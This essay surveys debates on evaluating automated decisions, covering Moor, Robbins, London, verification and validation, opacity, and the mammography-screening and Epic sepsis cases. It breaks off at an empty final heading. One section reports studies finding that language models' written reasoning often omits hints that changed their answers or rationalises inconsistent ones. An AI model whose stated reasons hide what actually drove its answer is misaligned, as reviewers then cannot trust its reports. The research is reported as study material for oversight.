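# Whether automated decisions must be open to evaluation, and what to do with systems that cannot be checked

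## The question and the terms it needs

Banks, employers, courts and armies now leave some of their decisions to machines. Whether they should depends partly on how good the machines' decisions are, which in some cases nobody can tell.

Some automated decisions are easy to evaluate. For example, a program that picks racehorses names a horse each afternoon, and the horse either wins or does not. After a few hundred races, anyone can count the wins and compare them with the result of backing the favourite every time, without understanding the program or trusting whoever sold it.

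Suppose a program ranks two hundred job applicants by "potential". The employer interviews the top ten and hires one, and she does well. Her success shows that she could do the job, but not that she had more potential than the applicant in eleventh place, whom nobody interviewed. The employer, the maker of the program and the applicants may also disagree about what potential is. Such a ranking makes sense only if people have potential in measurable amounts. *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments* (2023) looks at the assumptions about job seekers' attributes on which such tools are based.

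May people use a machine like the applicant ranker, and under what conditions? Philosophers and safety engineers have both worked on this question, mostly separately and with different vocabularies, so the terms need some care.

### Moor's two questions

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) proposed asking two questions whenever a computer makes decisions: what is the nature of its competence, and how has that competence been demonstrated? By competence he meant the ability to perform at a given level of accomplishment. He distinguished this from the power to decide, which people give to a machine much as voters give it to a president. A machine can have either one without the other, and his questions are meant to identify machines that have the power to decide but lack the competence.

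He illustrates the first question with a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority. It may sort people by seniority faultlessly, but that does not make it competent to judge whether the company should lay off a fifth of them. The same question applies to the applicant ranker. Its real competence may be in predicting which applications past recruiters liked, and "potential" may be only a marketing label.

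Answering the second question requires evidence. Moor was impressed that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a champion, but he wanted a substantial record of play against a variety of opponents before he would consider its competence established. He also accepted as evidence the justifications a machine can give for its decisions, and he gave them more weight where the standards for a good decision are fuzzy than where they are clear. Analyzing the program's internal workings could help too, though he thought a good enough performance would make this unnecessary.

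Moor expected economic pressure to discourage people from asking questions about automated decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists him among several philosophers, including John Ladd and Arthur Kuflik, who disagree on details but all hold that responsible people cannot hand over all their responsibility to computers. Somebody has to answer for the choice to use the machine, and that person needs a basis for that choice.

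### Efficacy and accuracy

That person usually gets an accuracy figure. Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that match a recorded answer. Efficacy is how well the system achieves the purpose for which people use it. The two can differ, as they can in betting on horse races. Suppose one program picks the winner in 40% of races, and each winning £1 bet returns £2. Over time, its owner gets back 80p for every £1 staked. A second program picks the winner in only 15% of races, but each winning £1 bet returns £8, so its owner gets back £1.20 for every £1 staked. The first program is far more accurate, but the second has greater efficacy for anyone who bets to make money.

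A medical case from Moor's article shows how easily a reader can mistake agreement with experts for efficacy. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s, advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That number measures agreement with specialists, who, as Moor noted, sometimes disagree among themselves about the right therapy. Measuring efficacy, meaning how many patients recovered who otherwise would not have, would take a different study.

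### Specification, verification, validation and proof

Engineers approach the same problem by first writing a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives the simple example of a program that squares its input. Its specification is that for every input *i*, the output *o* satisfies *o* = *i*².

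Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system and its specification serve the real need. Suppose a customer who needs the areas of circular lawns mistakenly orders a program that squares the radius. A tester enters 7, gets 49, and confirms that the program meets its specification, but every area it produces is too small by a factor of π. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, "Are we building the product right?" for verification and "Are we building the right product?" for validation. The standard from IEEE (2004), the engineers' professional body, makes the same distinction between conforming to requirements and satisfying the intended use.

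The applicant ranker may do very well on Boehm's first question. Its engineers can verify that it reads every application, ignores names and photographs, and sorts correctly by score. These checks don't show whether the score corresponds to anything the employer needs, which is Boehm's second question.

Tests check one input at a time. A formal proof shows mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification for every input the proof covers. Suppose the squaring program adds up the first *i* odd numbers, so for 4 it computes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This method is right for 1. If it is right for some number *i*, it is also right for *i* + 1, because adding the next odd number, 2*i* + 1, gives *i*² + 2*i* + 1 = (*i* + 1)². The method is therefore right for every positive whole number, including those nobody will ever test.

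No amount of testing could establish that much. But the definition has two qualifications. The proof covers only positive whole numbers. If a user enters −3, the program may well return 0, since it can't add the first minus-three odd numbers and may add nothing. The proof also concerns a model in which numbers have no size limit, whereas a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, with one bit for the sign, cannot store the square of 46,341.

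Testing the squaring program requires somebody to know that 49 is the right answer for 7. A test oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct, such as a multiplication table for the squaring program or the official result for the racehorses. Barr and colleagues observe that when testers have no specification and no automatic check to rely on, the final oracle is a human being who looks at the output and judges it. They also define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, and concede that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. For the applicant ranker, the human oracle would be a recruiter, whose ability to spot potential is as much in question as the program's.

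### Uncheckable, or only unchecked

"There is no way to evaluate it" can describe very different predicaments, and the remedy for one is useless for another.

Sometimes "cannot be checked" only means that nobody has tried. A bettor who buys the racehorse program and never counts its wins could check it in an afternoon against the published results. Many systems in use may be in this position, and for them the answer to Moor's second question is to check them.

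A system is uncheckable in practice when the evidence could exist but is too rare, late, expensive or dangerous to obtain. Moor mentioned computers that already made part of the decision about whether to launch missiles. A real attack would show whether such a computer could identify one correctly, but causing an attack as a test would be too dangerous. For a program that chooses where to bury waste that must stay put for a thousand years, the evidence would come too late. Money, patience and ingenuity can help in these cases. So can substitutes such as simulated attacks, but anyone who relies on a substitute has to argue that it resembles the real thing.

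A system is uncheckable in principle when no possible evidence would settle whether it did well. *Golem AI*, an essay that applies a puzzle from the sociology of science to automated decisions, argues that much of what people want from AI is uncheckable in this sense. If the aim is to make better decisions than humans do, agreement with human decisions cannot be the test. The evaluator needs an independent standard of a good decision, and the essay claims that no objective one exists for most complex decisions, including hiring and lending.

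The kind of output may also matter. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, distinguishes descriptive outputs from evaluative ones. If a camera system labels an image "man" and "black bag", a person can confirm the labels by looking at the image. If it labels the man "suspicious", the label implies that something about him is bad, and looking at the image again cannot confirm that in the same way. The label "potential" seems closer to an evaluative output than a descriptive one.

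How firmly hiring belongs in this group is debatable. *Golem AI* argues well against a bare claim that a program hires "better", but its reasoning is weaker once the employer has defined "better". If potential means sales in the first three years, the employer could test the ranking by hiring some low-ranked applicants as well as high-ranked ones and comparing their sales after three years. Few employers would pay for that, so the ranking would still be uncheckable in practice, though no longer in principle. Part of the original difficulty also remains, because no sales figure can show that sales were the right thing to care about. Still, an evaluator who is told that nothing could count as evidence should first ask whether anyone has tried to say what the machine is for.

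Sellers have reasons to blur these distinctions. A seller who has never measured how well a product works may claim that this can't be measured. Another may cite a high rate of agreement with past recruiters as proof that the product works, even though the buyer already doubted those recruiters' judgment.

### Opacity is a different complaint

A common objection to automated decisions is that nobody can follow how the machine reached them. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) and Durán (2025) both quote Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowledge. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A program can be more opaque to a recruiter than to the engineer who built it, and the engineer may understand next year what nobody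 understands now. Schmidt and Blatt think most advanced systems are opaque to nearly everyone, because no human could reasonably check all the logical steps and branching points in them.

Opacity, which concerns how a system reaches an answer, is different from uncheckability, which concerns whether the answer was any good. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes opacity as the inability of the person responsible to survey, in good time, the steps that lead from a known input to an output known to be desirable. On this description, somebody has already established that the output is desirable, and only the steps leading to it are obscure.

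Either condition can occur without the other. If the racehorse program is a neural network, its owner may have no idea why it favours a particular horse but can still count its winners. An employer might replace the applicant ranker with a published formula that gives five points for a degree, one for each year of experience and three for a good reference. The formula is not opaque, because any applicant can redo the sum, but it is exactly as hard as before to tell whether the person with the most points has the most potential. Making machines explainable therefore addresses only part of the worry about machines that nobody can evaluate.

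Opacity and missing outcomes interact. Moor thought that a bettor who keeps picking winners hardly needs to give reasons, and that reasons matter more as the record becomes harder to read. If that is right, opacity hinders evaluation most where outcomes are missing, because an evaluator there has little besides reasons to examine. It would also follow that people who accept good reasons as evidence of a good decision will count fewer decisions as uncheckable in principle than people who accept only results.

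### Four views

There are four main positions on what to do with machines whose decisions people cannot evaluate, or can evaluate only in part. The strictest is that people should not delegate such decisions, and *What machines shouldn't do* applies this to every machine with evaluative outputs. A more permissive view is that a good record of results is enough, even if nobody can follow how the machine gets them. Some of the people most worried about catastrophic failure think a dangerous system needs a mathematical proof of safety before anyone switches it on. Many engineers think people may use a system nobody can fully check if they keep it within operating limits (set inputs, outputs, purposes and conditions) that contain the harm it could do.

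## The view that machines should not make decisions whose efficacy cannot be evaluated

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks people have been arguing about how to control machines before settling which tasks machines should have in the first place. In *What machines shouldn’t do*, published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2025, he concludes that they should not have the task of evaluating. Put together with his related papers, the argument runs roughly like this:

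1. People should let a machine make a decision with serious consequences only if they can show that it makes such decisions effectively.
2. An evaluative output has no standard of correctness apart from the considerations behind it.
3. Current AI cannot supply those considerations.
4. So nobody can show that current AI evaluates effectively, and people should restrict machines to descriptive outputs.

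The basic demand that machines be effective is easy to accept. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) holds that using an ineffective algorithm is unethical however much control people have over it. If a face-recognition system at a border keeps picking out the wrong travellers, having an officer approve each detention doesn't fix the problem. But the argument needs a stronger claim, that even an excellent machine should not be used if nobody could ever find out that it is excellent. The best reason for accepting this claim is practical. A buyer who can't tell an excellent machine from a useless one has no more reason to trust the first than the second.

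*What Machine's Shouldn't Do* (Robbins, 2022), the abstract of a talk, adds the qualification that it must be possible "in principle" to prove that the machine's decisions are efficacious. A missile-warning computer meets that condition, although nobody can safely test it against a real attack. The rule therefore allows many decisions that cannot be checked in practice, as long as they could be checked in principle. The thesis does list the rarity of terrorist attacks among the problems of judging a counter-terrorism algorithm, but restricting the algorithm to descriptions would not solve that problem, because attacks would still be rare.

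### "Suspicious" and "good candidate"

Moral philosophers distinguish thin evaluative terms such as "bad", which express a judgement and describe very little, from thick ones such as "suspicious", which mix judgement with description. In his 2020 paper on opaque machines, Robbins explains that someone who calls a man suspicious may mean that he is alone, loitering in a ski mask and biting his fingernails, and also that there is something bad about this. Robbins would have a camera system report only "loitering" and "solitary" and let a person decide whether the man is suspicious. That person can check the report against the image and is responsible for the judgement.

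He uses an example to show why it matters who is accountable for labelling a person "suspicious". If the residents of a white neighbourhood keep calling the police about someone they call suspicious, that person has to deal with the police, and the calls signal that people who look like him are unwelcome. If the residents' only reason was that he is black, they have harmed him unjustly and others can hold them to account. An opaque classifier could label him suspicious for the same reason without anyone knowing.

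*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) discusses a hiring system that labels someone a "good candidate". Hiring committees disagree about what makes a candidate good. In universities, some members emphasize the h-index, a measure based on publication and citation counts, while others would rather read a writing sample. To judge whether such a committee did its job well, an outsider would look at its scoring rubric, its membership and its reasons for leaving out some criteria. According to Robbins, the outsider is evaluating these considerations themselves, and there is no separate fact about who was "good" to check.

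Robbins argues that a new employee's performance doesn't show whether the hiring committee chose well, because a terrible candidate may happen to do well in the job, and a better candidate may have been among those the committee turned down.

An example in the same paper complicates Robbins's rule. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked strange or bad to human observers but proved brilliant as the game went on. "This is the best move" is surely an evaluative output, yet people could verify it because the rules of Go define winning. So an output that uses evaluative words can still be checkable. The difficulty arises when there is no agreed purpose, or no way to trace success back to the decision. Robbins partly concedes this by treating games as a separate category. He thinks life outside games rarely resembles them. For example, someone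 who wears a suit to an interview and gets the job still doesn't know whether the suit helped.

### Why he thinks explanations do not help

If the considerations behind a decision are what matter, engineers could try to extract them from the machine. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output. A bank might learn that an applicant's income counted heavily towards a refusal and her age hardly at all.

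Robbins doubts that anyone can tell whether such an explanation is right. People use machine learning to find patterns they can't put into words, so an explanation in words has to be a translation, and nobody can judge a translation without knowing what the original meant. He compares the method to asking a second committee to guess, without speaking to the hiring committee, why it chose someone. He also cites an experiment by Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa (2024), who gave SHAP explanations to some participants with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning and withheld them from others. The participants who received the explanations found them confusing and classified no better than the rest.

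Even a faithful list of inputs would leave out information needed to evaluate a decision. A bank that sees "race" on the list can reject the decision, but a bank would normally keep race out of the data, and the model may still infer it from addresses, names or a combination of details that no human would think to check. SHAP also doesn't explain why an input matters, whereas colleagues can ask a committee member why the h-index does.

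These objections apply to explanations offered as a check on evaluations. Robbins accepts that explanations can be useful to science. If an explanation suggests that a reliable skin cancer detector depends on an unfamiliar feature of moles, researchers can test whether that feature matters, even if the explanation is imperfect.

In his thesis, Robbins also argues that a person who checks a machine's explanation must already know what a good explanation for that decision would be, so people could write the good reasons down as rules and would not need machine learning. This does not seem to follow, because people can often recognise a good reason that they would not have thought of. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found, and a committee member can be persuaded by a colleague's point about a candidate. Checking reasons takes some prior knowledge, but less than writing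 all the rules in advance.

### Moor on clear and fuzzy standards

Moor's 1979 article starts from a similar point but reaches a more permissive answer. Philosophers still discuss it, as Johnson does in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025). Moor separates decisions made under clear standards, where an observer can class each decision or series of decisions as correct or incorrect, from decisions made under fuzzy standards, where some are hard to classify. Betting on horses has clear standards, while choosing a career has fuzzy ones for many people.

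Grading is an example of why Moor gives justifications more weight when standards are fuzzy. Perhaps nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can read her reasons for each grade and judge how well she marks.

His example of a machine that could meet this demand was MYCIN, the program that advised physicians on infections. The physician entered laboratory results, allergies, kidney and liver function and the site of the infection. The program then applied more than 200 rules, each giving the conclusion to draw when certain conditions held. The physician could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and could therefore check a single recommendation without knowing the program's overall record. That record was unclear, since the specialists whose judgments produced the 75% approval rate sometimes disagreed.

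Moor and Robbins agree that reasons matter most when a decision can't be judged by its results, but they disagree about whether machines can give reasons. Robbins says that older AI was easy to explain because people had programmed its logic, and he recommends avoiding opaque models wherever a decision has to be interpretable. Much of his argument against evaluation by machines therefore applies only to opaque models.

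Taken literally, though, the restriction to descriptive outputs would let MYCIN name the likely bacteria but not recommend a drug, because a recommendation is a claim about what the physician ought to do. A more sensible reading would allow the recommendation, because the physicians who wrote the rules had already made the value judgements and the program only applied them. The thesis supports this reading, since it allows people to automate a procedure whose reasons they have already worked out and justified, even in a weapon, so long as a person stays in control of it.

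### Weizenbaum's refusal, and what Moor kept for humans

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum rejected the idea of waiting for evidence. In a passage Moor quotes, Weizenbaum called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or psychiatrist knows that nobody could tell a computer. He allowed that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in such work, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He saw the computer as an outsider to human life, much as a person can be an outsider to another culture.

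Moor replied that this confuses lacking information with lacking competence. A physician from abroad may treat the sick better than anyone born there, and a computer that will never have an infection may still be very good at choosing antibiotics. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous, since it could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and Weizenbaum had not shown that people must reject either. Moor could imagine a computer judge that supported its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. He thought this might never happen, but that people could find out only through experience.

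Moor set one limit, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them. He reached it after rejecting three broader limits, which would have barred computers from making decisions that people want to make, decisions that people make better, or decisions that people can't override. He argued against the third by imagining a world where computer-driven cars save many lives and accidents soar whenever a passenger takes over. Letting people override the computer there would cause deaths for no good reason.

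Moor's reason for the remaining limit is close to Robbins's. We judge decisions by our goals, and by definition there are no further goals to judge the most basic ones by. A computer's choice of basic values would therefore be uncheckable in principle, though Moor does not use that term. He also worried that the computer might choose values that harm us. He expected us to lose little by the prohibition, since people seldom revise their basic goals.

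Robbins thinks values are at stake much more often than that. A camera system that labels thousands of people "suspicious" determines which clothes and movements count as grounds for suspicion, even if it introduces no new basic value. In his 2020 paper, Robbins describes this as losing control over the descriptive content on which evaluations rest. Whether the loss is real probably depends on whether guards question the labels and so keep their own idea of suspicious behaviour. Guards who learned the job from the labels may have no other idea to compare them with.

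This concern would remain even if a machine performed perfectly in testing, as would Robbins's further claim that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. Several recent writers reject machine decisions entirely on such grounds. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that AI judges lack a normative rationale, and considers it an advantage that this argument does not depend on the judges making mistakes. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, appeals to dignity, arguing that when a judge or doctor who owes someone a decision hands it to an AI system, this degrades both people, even if the system always agrees with human experts.

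People who favour automation usually answer with what Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the Better Decision Argument. In the debate over a legal right to a human decision, this argument holds that the principles behind the supposed right entitle a person only to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox also gives a reason to doubt the rival argument that machines must not replace human decision-makers because opacity prevents them from giving the required explanation. The Better Decision Argument is weak in the cases that concern Robbins, because nobody can invoke it without some way of telling which decision is better. It also won't persuade someone who holds Susienka's view, since that view doesn't depend on which decision is better.

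### Whether descriptions are free of values

Robbins's positive proposal depends on descriptions that carry no value judgement, but his own example, "loitering", suggests they may be hard to find. The word implies that a person has no good reason to be there, so most people wouldn't use it for a woman waiting twenty minutes for a friend. It is a thick term like "suspicious", though a milder one.

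A system could avoid suggesting bad intent by reporting only that a man has stayed inside a circle of a certain radius for a certain number of minutes. The consultancy Sopra Steria's *Unlocking the power of computer vision* considers this and finds that such a report would mean nothing to the security guard who has to act on it. So the designers define "loitering" by a radius and a time, and the guard's screen shows the word "loitering" when someone meets that definition. A person may meet it without any bad intention, and the guard may well trust the screen anyway.

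Even the plainest description involves a choice of what to report. A system that reports a man's hood but not his shopping bag steers the guard's judgement, even though what it reports is true. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn of a related problem, that combining machine and human decisions can shift attention to whatever the machine handles, so that people neglect the moral side of the decision. If they are right, people may do little evaluating even when it is left to them.

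These difficulties weaken the proposal but do not defeat it. "Within five metres for ten minutes" contains a value judgement about when waiting becomes a security matter, but a person chose those numbers, and other people can see them and object. A learned label of "suspicious" may have no such numbers behind it. The defensible rule is therefore that people should make the value judgements in a system and state them openly. This is a weaker requirement than a ban on evaluative outputs, because it would allow a label such as "loitering" as long as anyone affected could find out what it stands for.

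### Whether "stays two years" can replace "good hire"

An employer might meet the rule by replacing the label "good hire" with a prediction that the applicant will stay for two years. The prediction is descriptive, and after two years anyone can check it for the people who got the job. (The applicants who did not are a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

But employees who stay longer don't always contribute more. One employee might stay for five years because no other firm will hire him, while another leaves after eighteen months, having built the company's most profitable product. A program trained to predict who will stay would rank the first higher, and it could be highly accurate while filling the firm with people nobody else wants to employ. The employer could check the program's predictions, but they would be less closely tied to the purpose of hiring.

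Using several outcomes reduces this problem. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a field experiment in which a company used machine learning to help hire people for white-collar jobs. The candidates selected this way were 14% more likely to pass interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. If productivity follows a bell curve, that gain would move an average employee to between the 58th and 66th percentile.

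This evidence counts against the claim that nobody can evaluate a hiring algorithm. Robbins is right that one employee's success doesn't prove she was the best applicant, and the experiment doesn't prove it either. But the experiment compares two ways of choosing, so an employer can learn that one leads to more productive staff on average without knowing who the best applicant was in any single case. Similarly, doctors know from trials that many drugs save patients, though they may never know whether a drug saved a particular patient.

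Passing an interview mostly shows that interviewers liked the candidate, so it still relies on the human judgement in question. Productivity is much better evidence, though it leaves out other qualities the employer values, such as honesty or kindness to colleagues. According to the paper's model, an algorithm can remove the human bias in its training data only if the earlier human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it will entrench the bias or make it worse.

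A system that predicts productivity seems to respect Robbins's concern if the employer using it has decided that productivity matters. The employer still has to decide that productivity is close enough to what the firm means by "good", but can do so openly, and applicants can dispute that decision. The employer breaks the rule again if the recruiter's screen labels the prediction "good candidate".

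### Low-stakes uses

*What machines shouldn’t do* concludes without qualification that people should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines. This would rule out a music service calling a song "great for a rainy day" and a phone picking the best of six nearly identical photographs, since both are evaluations. Few people would accept that, and an argument that rules out so much probably contains a mistake.

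In his doctoral thesis at Delft, Robbins suggests a narrower version, in which the outputs that need explanations are evaluative ones with morally significant consequences, such as surveilling, detaining or shooting people who might not be terrorists. An interview with him in Delta, a Delft publication, gives shooting a man, storing someone's data and accusing someone of fraud as examples of decisions that call for an explanation. Few people would demand an explanation for which photograph a phone selects as the best.

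Limiting the rule to serious consequences exempts the photographs and fits the efficacy argument, which applies only to decisions that matter. It fits less well with the worry that machines will change our values. One song recommendation does no harm, but a service that recommends songs to hundreds of millions of people every day might change their idea of good music more than a border camera changes their idea of what is suspicious. Robbins could accept that the worry extends to such services and stop exempting them as low-stakes, or keep the exemption and give the worry less weight.

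### Language models that give reasons

The claim that AI cannot supply its considerations was easier to defend when the machines produced only a score. A language model will write several paragraphs on why a candidate deserves the job and, if asked, explain why the h-index matters. Someone who follows Moor would now have justifications to evaluate, but whether these are the considerations that produced the answer is a separate question.

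Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Where the hint had changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually not have learned that the hint had affected the answer.

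*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates of failure using a different design, without planted hints. The researchers asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly each time. The paper reported a rate of such rationalising of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that usually left out the hint, so its answers could be consistent while its stated reasons omitted something that had changed them.

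All these models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates for newer ones may differ. A defender of Moor could also say that it doesn't matter what caused the answer. Lawyers assess a judge's ruling by its arguments, and a sound argument stays sound even if the judge thought of it after making up her mind. For a single decision that an expert can fully check, this defense seems right.

It is less convincing for hiring, where respectable reasons can be given for many different choices. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because of her surname and then writes that she lacks leadership experience. If she does lack it, the justification is true. A reviewer who reads the letter will find nothing wrong, and may still find nothing wrong after reading five hundred like it. The reviewer would do better to change only the surname and see whether the decision changes. This tests what the model does,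 and it works whether or not the model gives reasons.

### The demand that systems work before people use them

Some critics ask for less than Robbins does. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that scholars and policymakers debate whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it works. They want developers to show that a system does its job before anyone deploys it.

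This demand puts the burden of proof on the seller and doesn't ban any type of output. The seller of a program that ranks applicants by "potential" would have to say what potential means and produce evidence that the program measures it. Only then could the seller market this evaluative program, for the same reason that a company can't sell a medicine it has never tested. The demand also covers descriptive systems that perform badly, such as a face-recognition system that misidentifies travellers. Robbins's restriction on outputs would allow such a system, and only his separate requirement of efficacy would stop it.

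The two positions come closest to agreeing on tasks that no machine could perform. Raji and colleagues include conceptually impossible tasks among the ways AI fails, and a standard example is trying to read a person's criminality from their face. No evidence could show that such a system works, so a rule that requires evidence would permanently bar it. For hiring, the result of applying the rule depends on whether the employer has said what the ranking is for.

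## The view that a good record of results is enough

A buyer who wants evidence that a machine works can ask for its results or for an explanation of how it gets them. Many people think good results are enough. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended this view for medicine, where patients and doctors might seem to have the strongest claim to an explanation.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

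London's opponents expect a medical expert to justify a recommendation the way a structural engineer justifies a bridge. The engineer can explain why an arch will bear a load because engineers know the relevant forces and materials well. Doctors rarely understand how a treatment works that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and the reason it helps is still uncertain.

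London also thinks trust in explanations has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

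The mastectomy case shows only that theories of disease can mislead, and a theory of how a disease works differs from an explanation of why a machine gave a certain score. But London has a separate reason to doubt explanations of machine scores. Machine learning finds associations, which may not be causal. One system associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance that a patient would return to hospital. A doctor who learns this still does not know how to keep the patient from coming back.

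He proposes instead that developers test a system on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, and then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. He also says hospitals should use the system only for the task for which it passed these tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and should keep auditing it.

### What makes a process reliable

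Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave the view a theoretical basis in 2018 with what they call computational reliabilism. It adapts an older idea in the theory of knowledge, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis, though most could not explain how the retina works. Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, and in 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the idea to medical AI.

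They list four indicators that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which here include comparing the system's results with known ones;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold up when the assumptions or inputs change a little;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the knowledge of experts, who build the system and judge its results.

Only a system's history is a record in the everyday sense. The other indicators let people trust a system before it has much of a history, but they are weaker when nobody knows the right answers. For example, robustness doesn't imply correctness, since a stopped clock gives the same reading even when shaken.

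### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening provides about as strong a record of results as a system can have. In traditional screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with Transpara, an AI system that scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

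*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), describes a trial in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have made the woman ill. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due.

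The final results came out in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the result narrowly met that standard. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes a 12% reduction. That is the best single estimate, but chance could easily account for it.

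Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The higher sensitivity is not conclusive evidence of benefit. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared as interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found later or not at all. Sensitivity rises both when screening finds a dangerous tumour years early, which may save a woman's life, and when it finds a harmless one, which may lead to pointless surgery. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so even this record leaves part of the system's efficacy unknown.

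There is still strong evidence that hospitals can adopt the system without missing more cancers, and nobody had to know why Transpara gives a particular mammogram a 10 to obtain it. The evidence comes from radiologists working with the system, as they would in hospitals. A test of the system alone can be a poor guide to how well doctors will do with it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, physicians worked through written cases. The language model GPT-4 had a median score of 92% on its own, but physicians who could consult it scored 76%, against 74% for those who could not.

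### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model on much weaker evidence. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently.

Researchers usually summarise such a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

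The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives a reason for the gap. Epic dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. A model can score well under that definition by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help them. The problem was hard for staff to notice because, as Sánchez observes, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's performance across a population.

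A defender of records can fairly say that this failure supports the view, since the hospitals had a seller's figure and no independent record. The model's design supports it too. The 2018 version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors and is among the easier kinds of model to follow. In 2022 Epic released a second version that combines many decision trees and is harder to follow. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It had the advantage of training on each site's own patients, so the comparison doesn't prove that complexity helped, but it does count against assuming that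 the simpler model is safer.

The new version still raises many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops in the following 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model saves lives. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

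### A record belongs to one population and one version

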